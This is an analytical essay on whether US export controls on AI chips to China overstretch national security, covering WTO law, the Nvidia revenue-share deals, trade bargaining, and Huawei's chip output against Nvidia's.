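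The test conditions favoured the model. The testers had turned off its safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary version could not expect the same result against a real company. But a government with its own copy of a comparable model could remove the safeguards.

The test shows that a developer with enough compute can produce a model with real value to an attacker, but GPT-6.2 Astra is American, so the test doesn't show that any Chinese model can do the same. If an attack takes $50 of computing, export controls can do little to stop someone who already has the model. They have a better chance of preventing or delaying the model's training, which takes far more chips and is the stage targeted by the November rule on rented computing power.

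### How far the argument goes

The serious objection behind the word "overstretching" is that almost any useful technology has some military use. Armies need lorries, batteries, antibiotics and weather forecasts. If a possible military use were enough to justify a restriction, Washington could restrict practically everything it sells to China, and Beijing could do the same to the United States. Pointing to more military uses of AI therefore doesn't answer the objection.

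Supporters usually answer that the controls are narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the agency's national security objectives as "focused". The AI chip controls don't cover phones or ordinary laptops, and the November rule exempts recommendation software and lets Chinese companies rent moderate amounts of computing power. BIS does limit the controls, though it may have set the limits in the wrong place.

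A better answer is that advanced chips are scarce, hard to copy and decisive for the most capable models, whereas denying China a particular lorry would change nothing because it could easily get another. McGuire said that if China could meet its own demand for AI computing with domestic chips, "it would be a different conversation" about what American companies should be able to export. His argument therefore rests partly on scarcity, and it should weaken as Huawei's output grows.

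Without some such condition, the reasoning easily extends to other technologies. McFaul and Bresnick also found the PLA asking for commercial drones and robot dogs, and they conclude that it will benefit from advances in China's civilian technology sector. That is surely true, but militaries almost everywhere benefit from civilian technology, so an official can't use this conclusion to decide which exports to stop. McFaul and Bresnick did not try to settle which exports should be stopped, and they set aside the economic costs and the effects on relations with China.

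To justify a particular restriction, supporters need to show how much the product would add to Chinese military power and why a narrower rule would not work. For sixteen H100s in a PLA laboratory, a narrower rule already exists, because BIS can blacklist the laboratory. A narrower rule is much harder to devise for a commercial company that trains a powerful model on 50,000 chips and then publishes it. The buyer and the training are both civilian, and the PLA can download the model like anyone else, so if Washington wants to keep the model from the PLA, it has to hold back the company that would make it.

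## Whether the restrictions serve security or commercial advantage

Xi gave no test for overstretching. A fair test would require a government to name a threat, choose a measure that addresses it, and restrict no more than necessary. Refusing to sell H100s to a missile laboratory meets all three conditions, while a furniture tariff justified as defence fails the first. BIS has named several serious threats from Chinese access to AI chips, so the dispute is mainly about whether its rules address those threats and whether they restrict more than necessary.

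Commercial benefit alone is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a government can restrict a dangerous product and enrich its own companies at the same time. Cases in which security and commercial interests conflicted are more informative. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen set a standard for such cases in a speech at Johns Hopkins University in April 2023. She said that security measures against China were not designed to win a "competitive economic advantage" and that Washington would not compromise on them even when they hurt the American economy.

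### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty behind the World Trade Organization's rules on goods, comes closest to providing a formal test. It forbids most export restrictions other than duties and requires members to treat one another equally. A licence requirement that blocks chip sales to China but not to France probably breaks both rules unless an exception covers it.

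Article XXI(b) is the exception for security. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- the action relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods sold "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment;
- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

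The United States reads the words "which it considers" as governing the whole clause. This would make the exception *self-judging*, meaning that a member decides for itself both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and no panel may overrule either decision. The American view has a precedent from 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained to the GATT's members about American export licences that discriminated against communist countries, and lost by 17 votes to 1. The British delegate said that every country had to be the final judge of its own security. The obvious objection is that a member could then escape any trade rule by mentioning security.

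A WTO panel first ruled on the exception in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel could not review a security measure, and the United States, which joined the case as a third party, agreed. The panel disagreed with both and divided the decisions between itself and the member:

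1. The panel decides whether one of the three situations exists. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, or heightened tension or crisis, but political and economic differences are not enough on their own.
2. The member defines its essential security interests, though it has to do so in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely it must explain them.
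3. The panel checks whether the measure could plausibly protect those interests.
4. The member decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the transit restrictions were plausibly connected to it. The third step is easy to pass, but Saudi Arabia failed it in 2020. Another panel accepted that the country's break with Qatar was an emergency, yet found that this could not justify its failure to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports channels.

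The United States did worse than Russia at the WTO. In 2018 Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, on the grounds that a worldwide glut threatened American producers and so national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. On 9 December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States in all four, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. They found that the United States had not imposed the tariffs in time of war or another international emergency.

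Later that month the United States lost another case, over its rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". That panel said an emergency meant a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations. The United States appealed, but no judges were available to hear the appeal because it had blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024) reported that the case was still unresolved in September 2024.

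### China's complaint about the chip rules

Three days after the steel rulings, on 12 December 2022, China began a WTO case against the American chip controls, known as DS615. It challenged rules on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to a summary by USTR, the US trade office. Chinese officials used the language that Xi would later use in Shanghai, accusing the United States of over-generalising national security, as Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reported. They also called the controls protectionist. (The CHIPS Act in Kanth's title is an American subsidy law, whereas China's case concerned export rules.)

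The trade office's spokesman, Adam Hodge, replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. Washington still agreed to the consultations that begin any WTO dispute, but maintained that it did not have to defend a security measure there. The WTO listed the case as "in consultations" at the end of 2022. China could have requested a panel after 60 days, but does not appear to have done so. Winning would have brought it little, because the United States could have appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no members to hear the case.

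If a panel did hear the case, the United States could defend its restrictions on some sales more easily than on others. Chips for a Chinese military university fall under the second situation because they supply a military establishment. For chips sold to a hospital in Chengdu, the United States would have to show that civilian purchases in China generally supply the army "indirectly". Military-civil fusion supports that argument, but the argument would have to cover nearly every data centre in the country.

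Washington would otherwise need to show an emergency. It could cite Taiwan as a latent armed conflict, which might satisfy the standard in the Russian case. The Hong Kong panel's standard would be harder to meet because it requires relations to have broken down or nearly so, and the two governments are holding three friendly summits in a year.

A ruling would still not settle whether the controls are an overstretch. Article XXI lets the member judge what is necessary, so a rule far broader than it needs to be could pass if there is an emergency. Even a narrow, sensible rule could fail if the danger it addresses builds up over decades without ever amounting to an emergency. How Washington has used its controls is better evidence of whether they are an overstretch.

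### The 25% charge

The deals over Nvidia's chips are hard to reconcile with Yellen's standard. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H20 in China if it gave the US government 15% of the revenue. In December he offered similar terms for the much more powerful H200, but with a 25% cut (Varona, 2025, *Trump To Let Nvidia Sell H200 Chips To China For 25% Cut*).

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS from charging a fee for a licence, so the administration collects the 25% as an import tariff when the chips stop in the United States for testing. The White House called that stop a "security review", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*. heise online's *AI Chips for China* described the review as a way of passing off an export tax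 as an import duty. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that the charge is still an illegal licence fee, and that "revenue-for-access" is now American policy on AI chips.

Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He used the same law for steel. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the proclamation of 14 January 2026 applies the tariff to certain advanced chips "not intended for use in the United States". Using this law to tax chips that are only passing through the country is a clearer case of overstretching national security than most of the export rules.

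Supporters can reply that the government first judged the risk of selling these chips acceptable, and then saw no reason to leave all the profit to Nvidia. Officials said the H20 posed minimal risk because Nvidia had already sold it widely in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" and said it was in America's interest for Chinese companies to keep using American technology, according to *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks*. But the payment does not reduce any security risk, so it is at most an ordinary tax. One critic of the H20 deal warned that it made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee". The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

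The revenue from the H200 charge is too small to explain the policy by itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that the charge would raise $6.5 billion, or about 0.13% of US tax revenue, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At a rate of 25%, that implies about $26 billion in sales, so Nvidia had much more at stake than the Treasury did.

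When BIS explained its H200 rule in the Federal Register (2026), it did not mention the charge, but it had to classify the rule under an executive order on deregulation, where it said the rule's "primary direct benefit" was improving national security. That is a strange description of a rule that mainly makes it easier to sell AI chips to China, unless one accepts Lutnick's argument that selling them keeps China dependent.

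### The affiliates rule and rare earths

BIS has also bargained with a rule meant to stop evasion. Before September 2025, a company on its blacklist could buy controlled goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule ended this by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

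In October, China expanded its controls on rare earths, metals that car and chip factories need, and at the end of the month Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. In November BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year "in exchange" for Chinese steps, according to National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). China paused its new rare-earth controls as part of the same settlement. BIS had not decided that the subsidiaries were harmless, and it promised to keep evaluating during the suspension the security interests they raised, according to the risk-data company Kharon.

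The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. The document gives no reason and does not mention China. On the same day, Beijing announced a two-month extension of its own pause on rare earth export curbs (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January, and the affiliates rule will come back into force then unless BIS acts again.

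The bargain does not prove that the rule's purpose was commercial. Governments trade away real security measures for other security gains, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missiles. Arms factories and carmakers both need rare earths, and the Chinese restrictions had threatened to stop production in America and Europe. An official could reasonably have decided that losing access to the metals was more dangerous than letting some blacklisted firms keep buying through subsidiaries.

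Two details weaken that defence. The Busan settlement also covered soybeans and tariffs, so the trade was not confined to security. BIS also suspended the rule for every country, as Thompson Hine noted. Subsidiaries of blacklisted Russian and Iranian firms got the same relief, although neither country had given anything in return.

The chips had been included in such talks before. Lutnick said in July 2025 that letting Nvidia resume H20 sales was part of the negotiations over rare-earth magnets. Biden's officials had insisted they would not bargain over export controls. Once Washington began to do so, Beijing had good reason to treat every new control as a starting position for negotiation.

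### Dominance as a goal

American officials often describe aims that go well beyond defence. An executive order Trump signed in January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", citing economic competitiveness as one reason. In the government's AI Action Plan that July, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

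If dominance is itself a security interest, then any Chinese success in AI is a security threat, even a better video-editing app. The first part of the test for overstretching then can't identify any restriction as overstretching, because every restriction can be linked to a threat. BIS's H200 rule comes close to this position when it refers to "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

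Still, political language such as "dominance" is weak evidence about the purpose of any particular rule. Presidents also promise dominance in energy, space and sport, and an official who wants a lead in AI because of cyberweapons may use the same word as one who wants it for the stock market. The word is most useful as evidence when a rule has no narrower justification.

### What the controls cost

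The case against a commercial motive begins with the money American companies have lost. A government that wanted only to help its chipmakers would not shut its most valuable company out of a market as large as China. Nvidia reported in May 2025 that it had taken a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell, and that the new licence requirement had stopped another $2.5 billion of shipments that quarter. China is the largest single export market for semiconductors and accounted for 29% of world chip sales in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, though that figure covers chips of every kind, most of which the AI rules do not touch (SIA, 2024).

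But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic benefit if Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are short of chips. Nvidia's losses are good evidence that Washington did not design the controls to sell more chips, but they are not evidence against the charge that it wants to keep an American lead in AI products. Beijing complains about that commercial advantage most.

The refusal to sell the newest chips is better evidence of a security motive. A 25% charge on Nvidia's Blackwell chips could bring in far more than the same charge on H200s, but the administration has so far forgone that revenue. On the day BIS announced the November rule, Representative John Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He also mentioned America's lead in the AI race.

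The timing of that rule also counts against the view that Washington puts trade first. BIS announced it on 16 November 2026, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen to see Xi. The truce was close to expiring, and Trump wanted China to buy more American crops after his party had lost badly in the midterm elections. New chip controls put both the truce and the crop purchases at some risk.

Trump's officials may instead have wanted something to trade. BIS issued an interim rule, which it can revise after public comments close on 19 January, nine days after the truce is due to end. The administration may also have been divided. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that officials in Beijing blame splits within the administration for the latest curbs, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). If they are right,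 looking for one American motive makes little sense, since the people who want to sell H200s and those who want to close data centres to Chinese customers may agree on little. Whether Washington trades the November rule for soybeans or makes sacrifices to keep it would help show whether it was meant for bargaining.

### What Trump and Xi did about chips

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and announced no agreement on AI chips. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September produced new bodies for trade and investment, a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce.

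Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accompanied Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. His department had helped write the new chip rule three days earlier. China's account of the meeting promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI, but no change to the rule. Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately, China Money Network reported. A three-way meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin the same day also ended without a new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

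The consultant George Chen told Ng that farm trade was a relatively easy place to start and could build trust for harder subjects such as chips. Garcia Herrero thought Chinese negotiators should work "night and day" before the two leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

After the November rule, both Chinese ministries said that Washington had departed from what the leaders had agreed. The complaint is weaker if it refers to the 2026 meetings, because no published result of those meetings limits American chip controls. It makes more sense as a reference to the 2025 truce, in which the two countries agreed to pause "an escalating battle of export controls" (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). A large new control breaks the spirit of that agreement, whatever its exact terms.

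Trump also had three chances at the meetings to trade the chip controls for something he wanted, and he announced no such deal. This suggests that the controls are not simply a bargaining tool, though he may have offered a deal in private and Xi may have refused.

### "Small yard, high fence"

Jake Sullivan promised that the United States would keep such controls narrow, with a "small yard" and a "high fence", meaning that it would protect only a few technologies but protect them well. The scholars Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks had argued for this approach in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, partly as an alternative to broad restrictions on trade with China. In April 2023 Sullivan said that the chip controls covered a narrow slice of technology and were not a "technology blockade".

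Some American critics thought the controls were too broad almost from the start. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in *Foreign Policy* in October 2022 that the first chip rules were a victory for officials who wanted to hold back China's technology in general over those who wanted targeted limits. CSIS's complaint of "mission creep" is similar. The history of the rules gives the critics some support. BIS first aimed the controls mainly at China, but by November 2026 they had spread to shipments for Brazilian universities.

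Each extension of the controls closed a way around the previous rule, such as Nvidia's redesigned chips or Chinese companies' rentals abroad, so their growth alone does not prove overstretching. With those gaps left open, the controls would have protected very little. But the same reasoning justifies further extensions without limit, as long as buyers keep adapting.

Defenders of the controls usually reply that economic and military strength cannot be separated, so the controls could never have been confined to a narrow set of security technologies. A country with the best AI companies has more engineers, more tax revenue and better tools for its army. Trump said in 2017 that "economic security is national security". Congress made a similar claim in the Export Control Reform Act, that national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing.

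The reply is historically sound, since rich industrial countries have usually been able to build strong armies. But as a guide to policy it would justify restricting almost any trade, which is also the objection to the argument from military uses. The same Act, however, also tells the government to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to withhold goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Congress evidently thought officials could distinguish, at least roughly, a contribution to a country's military from a contribution to its economy.

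The controls on Blackwell chips are fairly easy to defend by that standard, because those chips are scarce and can train the models that worry intelligence agencies. The H200 policy is harder to defend. BIS has extended its controls to data centres in Malaysia while loosening them for buyers in Shanghai. If it is too dangerous to let a Chinese company rent large numbers of H200s in Johor, charging a tariff on those sold to Shanghai does not remove the danger.

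## Whether the restrictions slow China or speed its self-reliance

AP reported in July that American restrictions were spurring China to build its own technology, which is partly right. China's government wanted to make its own chips long before October 2022, but the controls have made it and Chinese companies try harder. That may undermine the controls' purpose, however good the security reasons for them, though Chinese-made chips still replace only a small part of what China can't buy.

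### Plans from before 2022

In 2006 China's government published a 15-year science plan that aimed to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. In 2014 it set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70% of core components and materials by 2025. In 2017 a national AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030, according to a commentary from King's College London. In the CSIS report *The Power of Innovation*, Kennedy (2026) wrote that China had sought to develop advanced technology at home for many years. He wrote that the technologies it chose, the way it supported them, and the importance of national security had changed over time.

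Xi's own reasons for seeking self-reliance also predate the chip controls. In April 2016 he told Chinese internet companies that depending on foreign components was like building a house on someone else's foundation. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), a collection of essays on Chinese policy debates, treats that image as the motto of China's industrial policy.

American pressure had some influence even then. In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors to several Chinese supercomputer centres, and a year later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors. But Chinese engineers had been developing that family of processors for years, so the ban can at most have sped up their work.

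Huawei's history fits less well with the claim that the restrictions spur Chinese self-reliance. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it in Taiwan. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. According to McGuire, Huawei then made no AI chips until 2024, when it had to rely on Chinese factories and produced a substantially worse one. Huawei was already designing its own AI chips before the cutoff, which at first set it back by several years.

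### What the controls added

China's government has spent more on chips since 2022. In May 2024 it gave the national chip fund a third round of 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds combined.

Xi also became more specific about chips. At a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, he called for self-reliance in AI and for a concentrated effort on "core technologies such as high-end chips and foundational software", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He admitted that China still had gaps in these areas. The Trump administration had begun requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 earlier that month, but Xinhua's summary does not mention it. Although the speech is good evidence of what Xi wanted, it is therefore only weak evidence that he was responding to the new licence requirement.

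That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Duchâtel listed among the plan's targets half of the world's capacity for older kinds of chips and breakthroughs in manufacturing at 3 to 5 nanometres, the kind of process that the best AI chips need. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing. A smaller number means that more transistors fit on the same area.)

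According to Duchâtel and colleagues, Chinese analysts describe the controls as "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration" and expect China to stay on the same course even if Washington relaxed them. If the analysts are right, the controls affect how fast China moves towards self-reliance.

The controls have probably changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than the government's. A company that could buy any Nvidia chip had little reason to choose Huawei's Ascend, which was slower and harder to program. Without customers, Huawei would have had less money for research and fewer people finding faults in its software. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) counts a protected home market among China's main advantages, because enough demand lets companies cut costs and pay for research. Washington has helped to protect that market for Huawei by keeping Nvidia's best chips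 out.

Huawei's sales have grown accordingly. It overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power after Washington tightened controls on the H20, according to the research group Epoch AI. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The US controls were not the only cause of this growth, since Beijing was also discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

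### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI compared Huawei's and Nvidia's total output in *H100-equivalents*, which count each chip by its speed on 8-bit numbers relative to Nvidia's H100. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a chip that does half as many counts as half an H100.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
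|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Epoch expects Huawei to make chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. About 540,000 of that comes from 1.07 million of the new Ascend 950, which does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each counts as about half an H100. The other 340,000 comes from 430,000 of the older 910C, each counted as about 0.8 of an H100.

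Epoch inferred the number of chips mainly from how much memory Huawei could get, and its estimate of smuggled memory is speculative. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon, but also Google, which designs its own AI chips. In practice, Huawei is probably further behind than the table shows, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier.

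Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. The best version of its 950 chip can move 4,000 gigabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300. If the Huawei chip costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch assumed, a buyer gets the same bandwidth for the same money. That makes Huawei's chips more useful for running models than they appear in the table.

### Why Huawei can't simply make more

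The main shortage in 2026 is of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply Nvidia. Washington restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks shortly before the restrictions began. Epoch expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026.

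Of the 1.5 million chips in the estimate, only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Smuggling in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year would raise the figure to about 11%, but Epoch called that quantity implausible, and it would cost more than $40 billion.

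Huawei's processors also depend on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC can't buy the machines that print the finest patterns, so it prints each fine layer in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and causes more defects. It fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects that twofold difference to last until 2030, as SMIC and TSMC both improve.

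A designer can compensate with a larger piece of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch's example, a factory that gets 70% of its 137-square-millimetre phone chips right would get only 12% right at 800 square millimetres. Huawei therefore reduced the two main pieces in its AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. At the example's defect rate, that would raise the usable share from 18% to 35%. The smaller pieces also help explain why the newer chip has no more raw computing power than the old one.

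The 910C also shows why production figures can overstate self-reliance. Engineers who took one apart found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. In 2024 Huawei used a shell company to get about $500 million worth of TSMC silicon, in breach of American controls. Some of the chips Beijing could present as a domestic success in 2025 were therefore Chinese mainly in design.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits so that it can fit in more transistors without printing them smaller. It calls the method LogicFolding and is trying it on phone chips first. The controls have clearly shaped this work, since Huawei is concentrating on a technique whose tools China can mostly still buy. But the first AI chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack more advanced layers. In Epoch's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei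 would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### How much computing power China has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch estimated these shares from customs records and domestic production figures, so the Chinese share includes chips made in China. Epoch counts chips by where they are, and a chip in Malaysia therefore does not count as Chinese even if a Chinese company rents it.

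A large part of China's AI computing power was smuggled in. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. The range is wide partly because Epoch drew in part on indictments and press reports. Trade statistics also point to smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

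China's largest data centres are also much smaller than America's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its electricity use from the cooling equipment, and its computing power from the chips Huawei had probably installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would have about the same computing power as the Horinger site, and would be half of the best Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

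### The gap between the models

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have been seven months behind the best American ones on average, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. The gap has varied between four and 14 months, and every model at the top of the index has been American. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that openly released models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leaders, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In Stanford University's annual AI Index, the top American model was ahead by only 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

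How many months Chinese models trail American ones depends on how the gap is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three methods. Suppose the best American model scored 100 on 1 January, a new American model scored 110 on 1 June, and a Chinese model scored 107 on 1 July. The Chinese model is six months behind if the gap is counted from the release of the American model it overtook, or one month behind if it is counted from the release of the American model just above it. The third method draws a line between the two American scores, which reaches 107 in mid-April and gives a gap of two and a half months. The analyst preferred to draw a smooth line because laboratories release models at irregular intervals.

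China is only months behind the United States in AI, though it has a tenth of the world's AI computing power and the United States has most of it. This is partly because a laboratory needs only a small part of a country's chips to train one leading model. American companies use many of theirs to serve customers and to run experiments, some of which fail. A laboratory that starts later can learn from published methods and copy what worked, and distillation lets it learn directly from the leading models. The shortage may therefore affect how many customers Chinese companies can serve more than it affects their best test scores. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, though lower prices and free models also explain some of that gap.

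### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke, and many commentators treated it as proof that the controls had failed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said K3 had "reset the AI race overnight". Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected China to produce such a powerful model until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap with the US, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

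K3's results were uneven. On a test of building web pages, in which people choose the better of two results, it scored 1,679 against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Decoder. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that test. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%. Overall, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, judged K3 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

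K3 was also weak at cyber tasks, one of the areas that worry Washington most. British and American government testers found that it performed "significantly below" the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best American models, and probably about six, and suspected that Moonshot had partly distilled it from them. He added that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to, so a shorter gap in time does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability.

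K3 is weak evidence of Chinese self-reliance unless Moonshot trained it on Chinese chips, which the company has not shown. According to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, Moonshot was looking for additional Nvidia Blackwell chips for K3's successor within two weeks of K3's release. AI developers often don't disclose their hardware, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had documented training on Huawei's chips.

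Moonshot's own expectations are more informative. It usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a delay implies that Moonshot could not easily move its work to Huawei's chips. However, the estimate comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access. The November rule allows moderate rentals and lets data centres apply for licences to provide more.

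The same report shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the controls from that of other obstacles. Z.ai had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November. It missed that date partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, which was their own decision and not an export control. The new chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released a model a quarter of that size, with a new design that it said could match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is accurate, scarcity may have pushed Z.ai to use its chips more efficiently.

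### Nvidia's argument and McGuire's reply

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. According to the newsletter ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?*, he said that Nvidia's technology was a generation ahead, but that Huawei "has got China covered" if American companies could not compete there. On this view, Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips will improve its software, and Huawei will eventually sell the result to the rest of the world. Huang also said that China was only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

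McGuire called that remark "patently false" and said Huang was exaggerating China's abilities so that he would be allowed to sell there. After the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. His main point was that Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. The forecast he used for 2026 was too low, but even the 1.5 million chips Epoch now expects are far too few to close the gap.

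Events since then have supported McGuire on quantity. In September 2026 Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Nvidia has therefore not yet lost many customers outside China to Huawei, though it has lost much of its business in China.

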